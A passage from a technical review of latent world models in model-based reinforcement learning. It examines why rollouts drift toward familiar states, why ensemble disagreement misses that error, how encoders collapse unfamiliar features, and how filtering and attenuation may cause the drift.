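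The error at each step of a rollout is the mean absolute difference between the decoded body positions and the positions the simulator produces when it replays the policy's imagined actions. If one joint angle is off by 0.1 radians, another by 0.3, and the torso height is exact, the error over these three values is about 0.13. Because heights and angles have different units, the error is more useful for following a rollout over time than for comparing different bodies.

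### Error and disagreement over 50 steps

The experiment produced 500 samples per time step for each kind of start. Error grew in prior rollouts from both familiar and OOD starts. Ensemble disagreement stayed low and stable from familiar starts, but it began high from OOD starts and quickly fell to the same level. The Gaussian and categorical versions of the RSSM behaved similarly.

Real observations made a large difference. In posterior-informed rollouts, which use them, predictions from familiar starts stayed accurate. Predictions from OOD starts had high error at first, but it fell as new images corrected the latent state.

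The attractor effect would produce the falling disagreement seen from OOD starts. Disagreement was lowest from familiar starts, yet the predictions still moved away from the simulator. This is in some ways a bigger problem for using disagreement to judge accuracy, because it can happen without an attractor.

Some of the error from familiar starts may come from timing. Suppose an imagined stride takes 10 steps and a real one takes 11. After 50 steps, the imagined cheetah has completed 5 strides and the real one about 4.5, so their legs are in nearly opposite positions. Ensemble disagreement stays low because each latent state in the rollout is an ordinary running state and each one-step prediction is nearly right. The error in body position is large, but both cheetahs run at similar speeds, so the prediction may still be useful for training a policy.

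The 500 samples are also not fully independent, because they come from 50 starting states in five trained models. Berger and colleagues do not describe a rule to prevent several of those states from being neighbouring steps of one rollout. The direction of the curves is therefore more informative than the exact width of their spread.

### How much of the error comes from replaying actions

The simulated body cannot adjust its actions when it replays a fixed list of them. This is a severe test for a body that needs constant balancing, because unstable physics can amplify a small displacement even if the world model makes no further errors. A one-legged hopper could land slightly early, push off at the wrong moment and fall over in the simulator, while it keeps hopping in the world model's rollout.

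Randomness in the latent dynamics should also cause some growth in error without a rise in disagreement, even when the ensemble works as intended. The images do not determine the body's exact position and speed, so a good model should allow for several possible futures. Each rollout follows one of them at random, and the simulator may follow another. Ensemble disagreement is meant to exclude this kind of variation.

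To test how much the instability of the body contributes to the error growth, researchers could start two copies of the simulator in slightly different positions, give both the same actions and measure how quickly they separate. If they separated as fast as the model and the simulator do, the instability would explain most of the error growth. Berger and colleagues do not report such a baseline. Whatever the result, low disagreement would not show that a prediction is accurate, because even a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty would be low for predictions that turn out to be far from the simulator.

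The decoder also adds error. This error is probably small for familiar states, because posterior-informed rollouts use the same decoder and remain accurate. Decoder error is harder to rule out for unfamiliar states. Some OOD starts come from imagined rollouts, where no real body position exists, so the simulator's starting position presumably has to come from the decoder. If the decoder's output is wrong, the simulator starts in the wrong position, and this error carries into the later comparison. Berger and colleagues report that the decoded pictures and body positions largely matched, but both come from the same latent state, so they can match and still be wrong.

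Because the ensemble is separate from the world model, its failure also does not show that every kind of disagreement would fail. One could instead train five complete world models and compare their predictions, which would take about five times as much compute for training. Each model would learn its own latent code, so the comparison would have to use decoded pictures, body positions or rewards. The models might disagree about the outcome of a fall that a single model's add-on ensemble treats as ordinary running. They might also share a bias, since they would train on the same data.

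### Adding up the uncertainty

One response is to record the disagreement at each step of the rollout. Suppose that from an OOD start the disagreement is 10, 6 and 3 in the first three steps and 1 in every later step, while from a familiar start it is always 1.

| Score | OOD start, 10 steps | OOD start, 50 steps | Familiar start, 10 steps | Familiar start, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current disagreement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
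| Highest so far | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum so far | 26 | 66 | 10 | 50 |

After a few steps, the current ensemble disagreement no longer distinguishes the two starts. The highest disagreement so far still distinguishes them for the rest of the rollout, and the summed disagreement distinguishes them if the rollouts are of equal length.

MACURA works much like the highest-value rule, because it ends a rollout at the first step where disagreement reaches a threshold. The threshold depends on the 95th percentile of disagreement after the first step of each rollout. A percentage-based filter, such as the one Liu and colleagues use, is more lenient. It keeps rollouts with brief rises in uncertainty so that useful exploration isn't discarded. For example, a filter with a 50 per cent limit would keep a 15-step rollout in which only the first 3 steps, or 20 per cent, are flagged.

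The safety method by Seo and colleagues also preserves early signs of uncertainty. It looks for the worst safety margin along a predicted path and treats a transition as a failure if ensemble disagreement about it exceeds a calibrated threshold. One uncertain transition can therefore count against every plan that includes it, even if later predicted states look safe.

*On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish et al., 2025) presents Infoprop, a later method that limits both the uncertainty at each step and its sum over the rollout. At each step, Infoprop estimates how uncertain the real next state remains given the model's prediction. This value would be zero for a perfect model, and it grows as the networks disagree more. The single-step limit is the 99th percentile of the values on recorded data. The limit on the sum is 100 times the 1st percentile, so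 a rollout can last about 100 steps only if its predictions are among the most certain the model makes. Infoprop applies both limits to each body variable separately and stops the rollout when any variable exceeds either limit.

For a one-legged hopper with known physical variables, Infoprop produced rollouts of up to 100 steps that stayed consistent with the environment, while an older method with a fixed schedule produced widely scattered predictions after only 11 steps. This is good evidence that accumulated uncertainty can be useful. However, its usefulness depends on the assumption that the model has negligible bias wherever the single-step limit allows it to run, meaning that predictions may scatter but their average is correct. If all the networks share a bias toward familiar states, their predictions can err in the same direction and add almost nothing to the accumulated uncertainty.

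Wen and colleagues calculate trust in a rollout by multiplying the trust values of its transitions. Their model learns how much evidence, $S$, supports each transition, and the transition's doubt is $2/(2+S)$. Evidence of 198 gives a doubt of 0.01, the minimum in their example, and a trust of 1. Evidence of 2 gives a doubt of 0.5 and a trust of about 0.5, so one such step roughly halves the trust in everything that follows. They considered carrying the uncertainty forward inside the latent state instead, but found that it settled after one step at a level that depended only on the current transition. Like a pointwise score, it therefore did not reflect earlier transitions.

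All of these methods would do better than the current disagreement on rollouts from OOD starts, but they would not detect the error that grows from familiar starts. In the table, the highest value for the familiar rollout remains 1, and accumulated trust would stay close to its maximum. The sum increases only because time passes, so a limit of 30 would end every such rollout at the same step, whether it was accurate or not, as a fixed rollout length would. Frauenknecht and colleagues limited MACURA rollouts to 10 steps because their threshold bounds the uncertainty of each step but not the accumulated error.

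Accumulated scores also produce false alarms. If a real cheetah stumbles and recovers, and the model predicts the recovery correctly, the high disagreement at the start still keeps the score high for the rest of the rollout. Stricter limits would then remove accurate experience of recovering from a stumble, which the policy needs. In MACURA's experiments with a simulated humanoid, thresholds that were too strict or too loose destabilised learning. Frauenknecht and colleagues suspect that the strict thresholds made the agent's training data too narrow.

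## How encoders map unfamiliar observations onto familiar codes

In a latent world model, either the encoder or the transition model can remove the information that a situation is unfamiliar. The encoder can give an unfamiliar picture almost the same code as a familiar one before the transition model predicts anything. Or the encoder can produce an unusual code, which the transition model then moves toward familiar codes step by step. Berger and colleagues describe this drift in the transition model, but the encoder could produce a similar symptom, since ensemble disagreement is low in both cases even though the model has not learned the situation.

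A new observation can correct a rollout that has drifted, but it can't restore information that the encoder discards, because it passes through the same encoder.

The experiment by Berger and colleagues reveals little about the encoder because they chose out-of-distribution starting states with high ensemble disagreement. If the encoder had given a strange body position the code of an ordinary stride, disagreement would have been low and the researchers would not have chosen that state.

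### Feature collapse

Feature collapse is the mapping of unfamiliar inputs to the same internal codes as familiar ones. Once it has happened, an uncertainty estimate that depends only on the code can't undo it. If $E$ is the encoder and $E(x) = E(x')$ for a familiar picture $x$ and an unfamiliar picture $x'$, then the disagreement $u$ is the same for both, whatever the action:

$$u(E(x), a) = u(E(x'), a).$$

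Suppose an observation of the cheetah consists of two numbers, the height of its torso and the height of an obstacle on the track. During training, the torso height varies but the track is always empty. An encoder that outputs only one number can keep the torso height and drop the obstacle height, and the decoder can always output zero for the obstacle.

| | Familiar observation | Unfamiliar observation |
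|---|---|---|
| Torso height, obstacle height | 0.7, 0 | 0.7, 0.3 |
| Code | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Decoded observation | 0.7, 0 | 0.7, 0 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0.3 |

This encoder reconstructs all its training data perfectly, so storing the obstacle height would not reduce the reconstruction loss. The ensemble receives 0.7 in both cases and returns the same disagreement. Comparing the real observation with the decoded one would reveal the obstacle, but a prior rollout has no real observations after its first state.

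Dropping variables also makes an encoder useful. *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (McAllister, Kahn and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a ground robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling is unfamiliar but harmless, and a robot that treats it as a danger will stop for no reason. But an unfamiliar obstacle should raise the uncertainty about a collision.

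One group of researchers used a variational autoencoder, whose encoder and decoder learn to reproduce pictures while a KL term keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution. They expected the encoder to filter out features that varied little in training, and the decoder to replace them with values typical of the training data. Their method therefore samples several codes for an unfamiliar picture, decodes each into a familiar-looking picture and passes these to a separate network that predicts collisions. If the decoded pictures differ in ways that matter for a collision, the predictions differ too, and the robot can act cautiously. In simulation and on data from a remote-control car, the method gave a better trade-off between time spent driving autonomously and crashes avoided.

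The method assumes that familiar and unfamiliar pictures vary in the same underlying ways. In the obstacle example they don't, so every sampled code would decode to an empty track and the predictions would agree. McAllister and colleagues also warn against relying on a single familiar substitute, because a car might interpret a foreign stop sign as "go".

### A two-sided condition on distances

An encoder avoids feature collapse if different inputs always receive sufficiently different codes. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, write the usual requirement, called a bi-Lipschitz condition, as

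$$K_L\, d_I(x_1, x_2) \;\le\; d_F\big(f(x_1), f(x_2)\big) \;\le\; K_U\, d_I(x_1, x_2)$$

for all inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$. Here $f$ is the network that computes the features, $d_I$ is the distance between inputs, $d_F$ is the distance between their features, and $K_L$ and $K_U$ are positive constants.

The lower bound prevents collapse, because inputs that are far apart can't have features that are close together. The encoder in the obstacle example violates this bound for every positive $K_L$, because it gives the same code to two observations that are 0.3 apart. The upper bound prevents a tiny change in the input from causing a large jump in the features. Without it, a network could separate any two pictures but generalise badly, since a little camera noise might change the code completely.

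Some codes are too small to satisfy both bounds. *Autoencoding Dynamics* (2025) considers an encoder that compresses movement around a circle into a single number. Any continuous map from a circle to a line gives some pair of opposite points the same value, which breaks the lower bound. Cutting the circle open avoids this, but then neighbouring points on either side of the cut receive very different values, which breaks the upper bound. A running gait is also a loop, but a latent state with 230 numbers has plenty of room for one.

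No continuous encoder that compresses pictures of 12,288 numbers into codes of 230 can satisfy the condition for every possible picture. Satisfying it for the pictures that can occur would be enough, but nobody can list those in advance. Pixel distance is also a poor measure of what matters. A change in the colour of the sky alters thousands of pixels, while a small obstacle alters a few dozen, so an encoder that preserves pixel distances may record the sky much more strongly than the obstacle.

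### Why training can cause collapse

The main early evidence on feature collapse comes from image classifiers. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) studies deep kernel learning, in which a neural network computes features and passes them to a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. The Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates are therefore reliable only if the network maps unfamiliar inputs far from familiar ones.

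The training objective of this method encourages collapse. It contains a term for how well the model fits the data and a penalty,

$$\log \left| K + \sigma^2 I \right|,$$

where $K$ is the matrix of similarities between the features of all pairs of training examples, $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and the bars denote the determinant. For two examples with similarity $k$, and with the noise left out, the determinant is $1 - k^2$. It is 0.75 if the similarity is 0.5 and about 0.02 if the similarity is 0.99. Once the model fits the data well, the optimiser can still reduce the penalty by moving features closer together. The RSSM's objective has no such determinant, so this explanation does not carry over to it directly.

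In one small demonstration of the effect, a network without constraints mapped a plane containing two round clusters of points onto a single line. It mapped a marked point from an empty part of the plane to the same part of the line as one of the clusters.

The other demonstration uses two moons, a standard dataset whose points form two interlocking crescents that the network has to tell apart. An ordinary classifier made confident predictions everywhere except along the boundary between the crescents. A deep kernel model with an unconstrained network also made confident predictions far from both crescents, where it had no data. Van Amersfoort and colleagues then constrained the network, and the resulting model, DUE, made confident predictions only near the crescents. However, these points lie in a plane, where distances are meaningful, so this is an easier case than camera images.

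### Spectral normalisation and reconstruction as cures

DUE combines residual connections with spectral normalisation. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so a block computes $x + g(x)$ instead of $g(x)$. Spectral normalisation rescales a layer's weights to limit how much the layer can stretch distances. If $g$ stretches them by a factor of at most $c$, and $c$ is below 1, the triangle inequality gives

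$$(1-c)\,\|x-y\| \;\le\; \big\|\,x + g(x) - y - g(y)\,\big\| \;\le\; (1+c)\,\|x-y\|.$$

Each block therefore satisfies both bounds, but the guarantee weakens with depth. With $c = 0.5$, ten successive blocks could shrink a distance to about a thousandth of its original size or stretch it to about 58 times that size. Layers that reduce the image's resolution can break the lower bound.

The constrained networks were much better at detecting unfamiliar images. The classifiers' training images came from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and the unfamiliar images were photographs of house numbers. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image receives a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so 50 per cent is chance. AUROC rose from 49.8 to 95.9 per cent for one deep kernel method and from 87.6 to 95.8 per cent for another. But the constrained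 networks also had a different architecture, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the constraint.

Mukhoti and colleagues found that a simple method detects unfamiliar inputs well once the features have this structure. They trained a classifier with spectral normalisation, fitted one normal distribution to the features of each class, and treated low density as a sign of unfamiliarity. On the same pair of datasets, the method reached an AUROC of 97.9 per cent, about the same as an ensemble of five networks. In a separate test, two older architectures without the constraints gave pictures of clothing much the same feature densities as handwritten digits. A constrained residual network separated the two better.

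Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023) later reported less favourable results in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*. They confirmed that the bi-Lipschitz constraints reduce collapse, but attributed most of the reduction to the residual connections. The constraints could improve the detection of unfamiliar images on simple datasets, but did not help significantly on harder ones, such as the 100-class CIFAR-100. The constraints also made classification less accurate when the test images differed from the training images. For example, a network that had to store colour did worse on coloured digits after training on ordinary ones. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that features irrelevant to the task introduce misleading correlations.

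They also tested a reconstruction loss, which is more relevant here because the RSSM trains with one. It did not prevent collapse in their experiments. Some features that the classifier did not need disappeared completely, and the small gains on handwritten digits did not extend to CIFAR-100. These experiments do not test the RSSM directly, because they added reconstruction to a classification loss, whereas reconstruction is a main part of the RSSM's training signal. But as the obstacle example shows, even a perfect reconstruction score would not rule out collapse on unfamiliar observations, because the score covers only pictures like those in training.

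Broader training data helped more. When DUE's network trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, before training on CIFAR-100, its score for detecting unfamiliar images was 90.2 out of 100, up from 81.7 with CIFAR-100 alone. Its accuracy also rose. This makes sense if an encoder keeps the variables that varied in its training data, because a broader collection varies in more ways.

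### The latent vector field of an autoencoder

Feature collapse can happen in a single pass through the encoder, but repeated passes can produce a gradual pull that looks more like the attractor effect. *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models* (Fumero, Moschella et al., 2025) studied this pull in autoencoders and was presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026.

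Their procedure takes a code $z$, decodes it into a picture with the decoder $D$, and encodes that picture again. The result and the displacement are

$$f(z) = E(D(z)), \qquad v(z) = f(z) - z.$$

The latent vector field assigns to each code $z$ the displacement $f(z) - z$, where $f$ decodes the code and encodes the result again. The encoder and decoder already define this field, so it needs no further training. Applying $f$ repeatedly gives a trajectory, $z_{k+1} = f(z_k)$, which stops at a fixed point, where $f(z^*) = z^*$.

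Whether nearby codes converge to a fixed point depends on the Jacobian $J$, the matrix of the derivatives of $f$. If a code starts a small distance $e$ from the fixed point, one pass gives

$$f(z^* + e) \approx z^* + J e,$$

and $n$ passes leave a distance of about $J^n e$. This shrinks to zero if every eigenvalue of $J$ at the fixed point is below 1 in absolute value, which makes the fixed point an attractor.

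The one-dimensional map $f(z) = \tanh(2z)$ illustrates the effect. Its fixed points are 0 and about ±0.96. The slope at 0 is 2, so codes near 0 move away from it, but the slope at the other two is about 0.17, so those two are attractors. A code that starts at 0.1 reaches 0.95 after six passes. One that starts at 3, well outside the usual range, reaches 0.96 after three, so two codes that began nearly 3 apart end up in almost the same place.

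Collapse and attraction can also occur separately. The encoder in the obstacle example has $f(z) = z$, so all its arrows have length zero and it has no attractors, even though it loses the obstacle at once.

Ordinary training tends to make $f$ contractive, at least near the training data. One reason is weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. For a network whose layers have weight matrices $W_1, \dots, W_L$ and whose activation functions do not stretch distances, the most the whole network can stretch a distance is the product

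$$\|W_1\|\,\|W_2\| \cdots \|W_L\|.$$

If each of four layers multiplied distances by at most 0.9, every pass would shrink them to at most 66 per cent of their original size. Smaller codes, noise in the training pictures and the KL term of a variational autoencoder also promote contraction. In a test of 12 kinds of untrained image network, the outputs varied less than the inputs in every case, so some contraction exists before training.

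### Attractors, data density and unfamiliar images

Autoencoders tend to move their inputs toward common data, which is easiest to see in one trained to remove noise. A noisy picture probably began as a common picture, so the best correction moves it toward the denser part of the data. For a small noise variance $\sigma^2$, the correction is approximately $\sigma^2 \nabla \log p(x)$, where $p$ is the density of the data and the gradient points in the direction of its fastest increase.

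Fumero and colleagues extend this to other autoencoders with a theorem. If the map is contractive and the autoencoder is well trained, the displacement has a positive component in the direction of rising latent density. Their proof assumes that a single contractive region contains every fixed point, but such a region can have only one fixed point, and their trained networks have many. The proof also assumes that codes closer to the fixed points have higher density, which may not hold if the density is uneven. The theorem therefore explains what happens around one attractor better than it describes a whole trained network.

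An autoencoder for handwritten digits had one attractor at the start of training and more as training continued. In tests of code sizes from 2 to 512 numbers, the smallest codes produced attractors that closely resembled individual training images. During training, repeated passes through the autoencoder starting from random noise increasingly ended at attractors similar to those reached from real digits, but the paths from noise and from digits became easier to tell apart.

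Their OOD test relies on this difference between paths. An unfamiliar image can lie in the same basin of attraction as familiar ones, so its endpoint alone may not distinguish it from them. The researchers therefore averaged the distance to the nearest training attractor over the whole path. They used an autoencoder trained to fill in hidden parts of ImageNet photographs, found the attractors of 2,000 training images, and tested images from four other collections. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar images that each method wrongly accepted when its threshold was set to accept 95 per cent of familiar ones.

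| Method | SUN397 (scenes) | Places365 (scenes) | Textures | iNaturalist (plants and animals) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance along the path to training attractors | 29.6 | 29.9 | 25.9 | 29.9 |
| Distance to nearest training features | 100 | 100 | 34.5 | 86.4 |
| Mahalanobis distance to training features | 82 | 88 | 43 | 31 |
| Reconstruction error | 91.8 | 91.6 | 98.4 | 99.2 |

The Mahalanobis distance accounts for how widely the training features spread in each direction. It nearly matched the path method on iNaturalist but did much worse on scenes. The nearest-feature method averaged over 2,000 neighbours, which blurs local differences, so it might have done better with fewer. Reconstruction error did worst overall, although it would have worked in the obstacle example. An autoencoder can evidently reproduce many unfamiliar photographs too well for the error to distinguish them from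 familiar ones. Even the path method accepted more than a quarter of the unfamiliar images.

### From repeated encoding to a rollout

The arrows in an autoencoder and the movements in a world model's rollout have different meanings. The two procedures are

$$z_{k+1} = E(D(z_k)) \qquad \text{and} \qquad z_{t+1} \sim p(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t).$$

In the autoencoder, $k$ counts repeated passes over an image that should stay the same. The ideal displacement for a familiar code is zero because there are no actions and no time passes. In the rollout, $t$ counts time steps, and the ideal displacement matches how the real environment would change after the action $a_t$, so the code of a running cheetah has to keep moving.

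*Autoencoding Dynamics* shows how a latent vector field can be trained to represent real movement. Its loss combines reconstruction error with two penalties for mismatches between the latent movement and the real movement around the circle. Its arrows approximate motion in time, whereas the arrows that Fumero and colleagues study are a by-product of imperfect reconstruction.

Their results are therefore evidence that ordinary training can create a pull toward common data in a latent space, but not that this pull causes the attractor effect. An RSSM does not decode and re-encode its predictions during a prior rollout, so the autoencoder's pull does not act on them, and any drift has to come from the transition model or the policy. The pull would act on a world model that decodes each prediction into an image and re-encodes it for the next step, because that model would apply the map $E(D(z))$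 at every step.

Fumero and colleagues also found signs of contraction outside autoencoders. They repeatedly fed the final internal representations of two small language models back in as inputs for 300 passes. The changes between passes shrank, and the representations stayed bounded. They describe this evidence as preliminary, and it still concerns repeated passes rather than predictions about an environment.

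To test whether the two pulls are related, a researcher could take many unfamiliar latent states in a trained RSSM, decode and re-encode each one once with the memory held fixed, and record the displacement. The researcher could then measure the transition model's one-step error from the same states. If the displacements and errors pointed in similar directions much more often than chance, the two pulls might have a common cause, such as the way training shapes the latent space. To check for collapse in the encoder, the researcher could place the simulated cheetah in unfamiliar positions and train a new network to recover each position from its latent state. If the network succeeded on positions it had not trained on, the encoder would have kept the information, and any later loss would have to come from the transition model.

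## How training could make latent transitions drift toward familiar states

Nobody has yet established why the latent rollouts in *Biased Dreams* drift toward familiar states. Berger and colleagues suspect the inductive biases (built-in assumptions that favour some solutions over others) of latent dynamics models based on variational autoencoders, but they do not say which bias is responsible. They argue that a better uncertainty estimate alone would not solve the problem, and that the latent dynamics may have to change.

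Like a variational autoencoder, an RSSM draws part of each code at random and has a KL term that favours predictable codes. It also infers each latent state without using later pictures. Any of these features could cause the drift, but so could features unrelated to variational autoencoders, such as the recurrent network that updates the memory.

Berger and colleagues trained the categorical RSSM with KL balancing, which moves the transition model's prediction toward the observation-corrected state more than the reverse. The drift appeared in both versions of the RSSM, so KL balancing does not remove it.

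### Inference that cannot revise the past

Filtering estimates the state at each moment from the pictures up to that moment. Smoothing also uses later pictures, so it can revise an earlier estimate. An agent has to filter while it acts, because the later pictures don't exist yet. The RSSM also filters during training, even though the whole recording is available then.

Becker and Neumann explain the consequence with a story. A stranger holding a box says there is a hamster inside, and you believe it. Then a cat jumps out. With smoothing, you would conclude that the stranger lied. But filtering doesn't let you change your earlier belief, so you conclude that the hamster turned into a cat and learn that hamsters sometimes do this.

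Given the whole recording, the correct distribution of the latent state is

$$p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, a_t, \dots, o_t, o_{t+1}, \dots),$$

which depends on later pictures and actions that the RSSM's representation model ignores. The training objective therefore generally can't reach the log-probability of the data, even for a simple linear system. The transition model has to account for any conflict between an earlier estimate and a new picture, which it can do only by treating the correction as a real event.

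Becker and Neumann use this to explain why an RSSM overestimates randomness. They do not discuss attractors, but the same process could also create a pull toward familiar states. As an invented example, suppose a recording contains 1,000 pictures of a running cheetah and 10 of a fallen one. The representation model mistakes 1 per cent of the running cheetahs for fallen ones and 10 per cent of the fallen cheetahs for running ones. The next picture always corrects the mistake, and no cheetah really falls or gets up between pictures.

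| First estimate | Cases | Estimate changes at the next picture | Transition the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 991 | 1 | 0.1% fall in one step |
| Fallen | 19 | 10 | 53% get up in one step |

In a prior rollout, only about 2 per cent of fallen cheetahs would still be down after five steps. Rollouts drift toward running because fallen cheetahs are rare, so a large share of the apparent falls are running cheetahs mistaken for fallen ones. The two are unlikely to be confused when the picture is clear, but similar mistakes about speed are more plausible.

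### The linear experiment

Becker and Neumann tested their argument on an artificial system whose correct answer they knew. Its state consists of four numbers and changes according to

$$z_{t+1} = A z_t + \text{noise}, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0.2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 0.2 \\ -0.2 & 0 & 0.95 & 0 \\ 0 & -0.2 & 0 & 0.95 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The transition noise has a variance of 0.01, and each observation is the state plus noise with a variance of 0.025. They generated 1,000 sequences of 50 steps and learned $A$ and the transition noise with each kind of inference. They fixed everything else in the generative model at its true value.

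Averaged over ten random seeds, the matrix learned with smoothing was about ten times closer to the true one than the matrix learned with the RSSM's filtering. The noise variance was correct with smoothing but far too high with filtering. A neural network that did the smoothing performed much like the exact formula, so the objective mattered more than the type of inference model.

Errors in the learned matrix matter for the attractor effect mainly if they make the matrix contract too strongly. All the eigenvalues of $A$ have an absolute value of about 0.995, so the real oscillation keeps about 78 per cent of its size over 50 steps. Becker and Neumann report only the distance between the learned matrix and $A$, which doesn't show whether the learned matrix contracts more or less than $A$. For example, $0.95A$ and $1.05A$ are equally far from $A$, but over 50 steps the first would shrink a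 state to about 6 per cent of its size and the second would enlarge it about ninefold. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can distort the learned dynamics, but not that it makes them contract too strongly.

### The variational recurrent Kalman network

Becker and Neumann replaced filtering with smoothing in an RSSM by adding a recurrent network that runs backward over the encoded images, so that each latent state could depend on later images. The resulting agents earned less reward. Becker and Neumann suggest that the RSSM's exaggerated noise protects the policy from overconfident predictions, and that smoothing removes this protection.

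They then designed a model called the variational recurrent Kalman network (VRKN). Its encoder turns each picture into an estimate of the latent state and a variance for that estimate. A Kalman update, the standard way to combine two normally distributed estimates, weighs the encoder's estimate against the model's prediction. Known equations then pass information from later pictures back to earlier states, without additional learned parameters. To represent epistemic uncertainty, the VRKN uses Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the transition network so that repeated predictions differ.

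The VRKN matched the RSSM on standard control tasks. It did better when moving walls or discs hid part of the scene, when the agent received only every fourth to eighth image, and when the agent had to combine infrequent images with frequent joint readings. These comparisons measured reward, not where unfamiliar rollouts went, so they don't show whether smoothing weakens the attractor effect.

The VRKN would also be a poor test of that question because contraction is part of its design. At each step it multiplies every number in the latent state by a factor and adds an offset. Becker and Neumann limit the factor to between 0.1 and 0.99 to keep training stable. At 0.99, a difference between two states shrinks to about 61 per cent of its original size over 50 steps if the offsets are the same. But the factors and offsets depend on the current state and action, so a transition can still increase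 the difference.

The same limit may matter for *Biased Dreams*. In its appendix, Berger and colleagues describe applying the function from Becker and Neumann's paper to a "transition matrix output". A standard RSSM has no transition matrix, so the sentence may be left over from the shared code or refer to some other output. If the trained models did contain the limit, the implementation would account for some of their convergence.

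### Noisy latent states and shrinking slopes

Random errors in the input of a regression make its slope smaller, an effect that statisticians call attenuation. Let $x$ be the true state, with mean zero and variance $\sigma_x^2$, and let the next state be $y = \beta x + \varepsilon$. The regression receives only a noisy version of the state, $z = x + e$, where the error $e$ has variance $\sigma_e^2$ and is independent of everything else. The least-squares slope is the covariance of $y$ and $z$ divided by the variance of $z$:

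$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\beta x + \varepsilon,\; x + e)}{\operatorname{Var}(x + e)} = \beta\,\frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_e^2}.$$

If the state never changes, $\beta$ is 1. With a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, the learned slope is then $1/1.25 = 0.8$, the value used without derivation in the one-dimensional example of the attractor effect.

*Causal Dantzig* (2017) points out that, for a single prediction, the smaller slope gives the best linear prediction from the noisy input. A reading of 5 is unusually high, so in the training data it more often comes from a smaller state plus a positive error, and 4 is the best guess. Because the state doesn't change, 4 is also the best guess for every later step, but a rollout multiplies by 0.8 again each time, as if each prediction contained a new measurement error.

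The noise also makes the model overestimate how much the state changes at random. If the next latent state is another noisy reading, its variance is 1.25, of which the regression explains $0.8^2 \times 1.25 = 0.8$. The model treats the remaining 0.45 as random change, although the real state never changes. If a long rollout adds random change with this variance at every step, the effect of the starting state fades and the rollout's states come to resemble ordinary training data, with the same variance of $0.45/(1 - 0.64) = 1.25$.

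Neither Berger and colleagues nor Becker and Neumann make this calculation, so it is an inference that an RSSM learns in this way. Its transition model is similarly trained on randomly drawn latent states, and if the random draws in two consecutive states are independent, they act like measurement errors. Smoothing can avoid this by drawing the two states together, so that a constant state has the same value in both draws. In an RSSM, however, the representation model also receives the previous draw and may carry part of its error into the next state. That would weaken the attenuation, as would a memory that has collected information from many pictures.

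*Learning the Linear Quadratic Regulator from Nonlinear Observations* (2020) treats encoded observations as noisy inputs to a regression that predicts the next encoded observation from the current one. It uses the theory of regression with noisy inputs to prove that this regression recovers the system. Latent states are plausibly somewhat noisy in practice too. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) trained separate networks to recover physical variables from the latent states of three world models. The networks recovered positions well but velocities less accurately, especially when the world models had learned from images.

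Very little noise would be enough to cause a slow drift. A noise variance of 0.01 with a signal variance of 1 gives a slope of 0.99, which shrinks the state to about 61 per cent of its original size over 50 steps. The disagreement in *Biased Dreams* fell to the familiar level much more quickly, so attenuation would need larger errors to explain the whole effect.

A recurrent or other nonlinear network can pull states toward the denser parts of the data rather than toward a single point. When its inputs are noisy, its best prediction includes a correction in that direction, like the one a denoising autoencoder learns. For a running cheetah, this correction could pull unusual body positions toward the running cycle while leaving the movement around the cycle almost unchanged.

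*SkipWorld* (2026), a method for visual navigation, trains a world model on its own predicted latent states but keeps the true future states as targets, so that the model learns to recover from its errors. This is useful when a rollout has drifted away from a familiar path that the real system is still following. If the real system has left the path too, the same correction could make the model predict a recovery that doesn't happen.

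### Recurrent memory

In the RSSM, a gated recurrent unit (GRU) updates the deterministic memory. Its basic operation is a weighted average:

$$h_t = (1 - g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t\,c_t.$$

Here $h$ is the memory, $c_t$ is a new candidate value between −1 and 1, and the gate $g_t$ is a number between 0 and 1. The network calculates a separate gate and candidate for each entry of the memory. Entries that start between −1 and 1 therefore stay in that range, which prevents the memory from growing without limit.

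The memories of two rollouts can stay within a fixed range without contracting, or moving closer together. If both rollouts had a gate of 0.2 and the same candidate value, the difference between their memories would shrink by 20 per cent per step. But the gate and the candidate also depend on the old memory, so they can differ between the rollouts, and the difference between the memories can grow.

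Control engineers study when it has to shrink. *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks* (2020) gives conditions on the weights that guarantee incremental input-to-state stability, and *Recurrent Neural Network-based Internal Model Control design for stable nonlinear systems* (2021) gives a condition for each layer of a deeper network. For two trajectories $a$ and $b$ with inputs $v$, the property requires

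$$\|h^a_k - h^b_k\| \le B\big(\|h^a_0 - h^b_0\|,\,k\big) + G\Big(\max_{j<k}\|v^a_j - v^b_j\|\Big).$$

The function $B$ falls to zero as the number of steps $k$ grows, and $G$ is zero when the inputs are identical. So two memories that receive the same inputs converge, whatever their starting values.

Forgetting quickly is useful in a filter because, while pictures keep arriving, the network can discard a wrong initial memory and rely on the new pictures. An RSSM could learn to do this during training with little penalty. In a prior rollout, however, the memory and the random component are the only record of how the rollout began, so forgetting removes the information that the cheetah had fallen.

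The stability conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and *Lur'e-Postnikov Stability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Systems* (2025) describes them as conservative because they rely on worst-case bounds. A GRU that fails the test may therefore still contract on the states it actually visits. Passing the test also doesn't guarantee that the full system contracts, because in a closed-loop rollout the memory influences its own later inputs through the random component and the policy's actions.

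### Short training sequences

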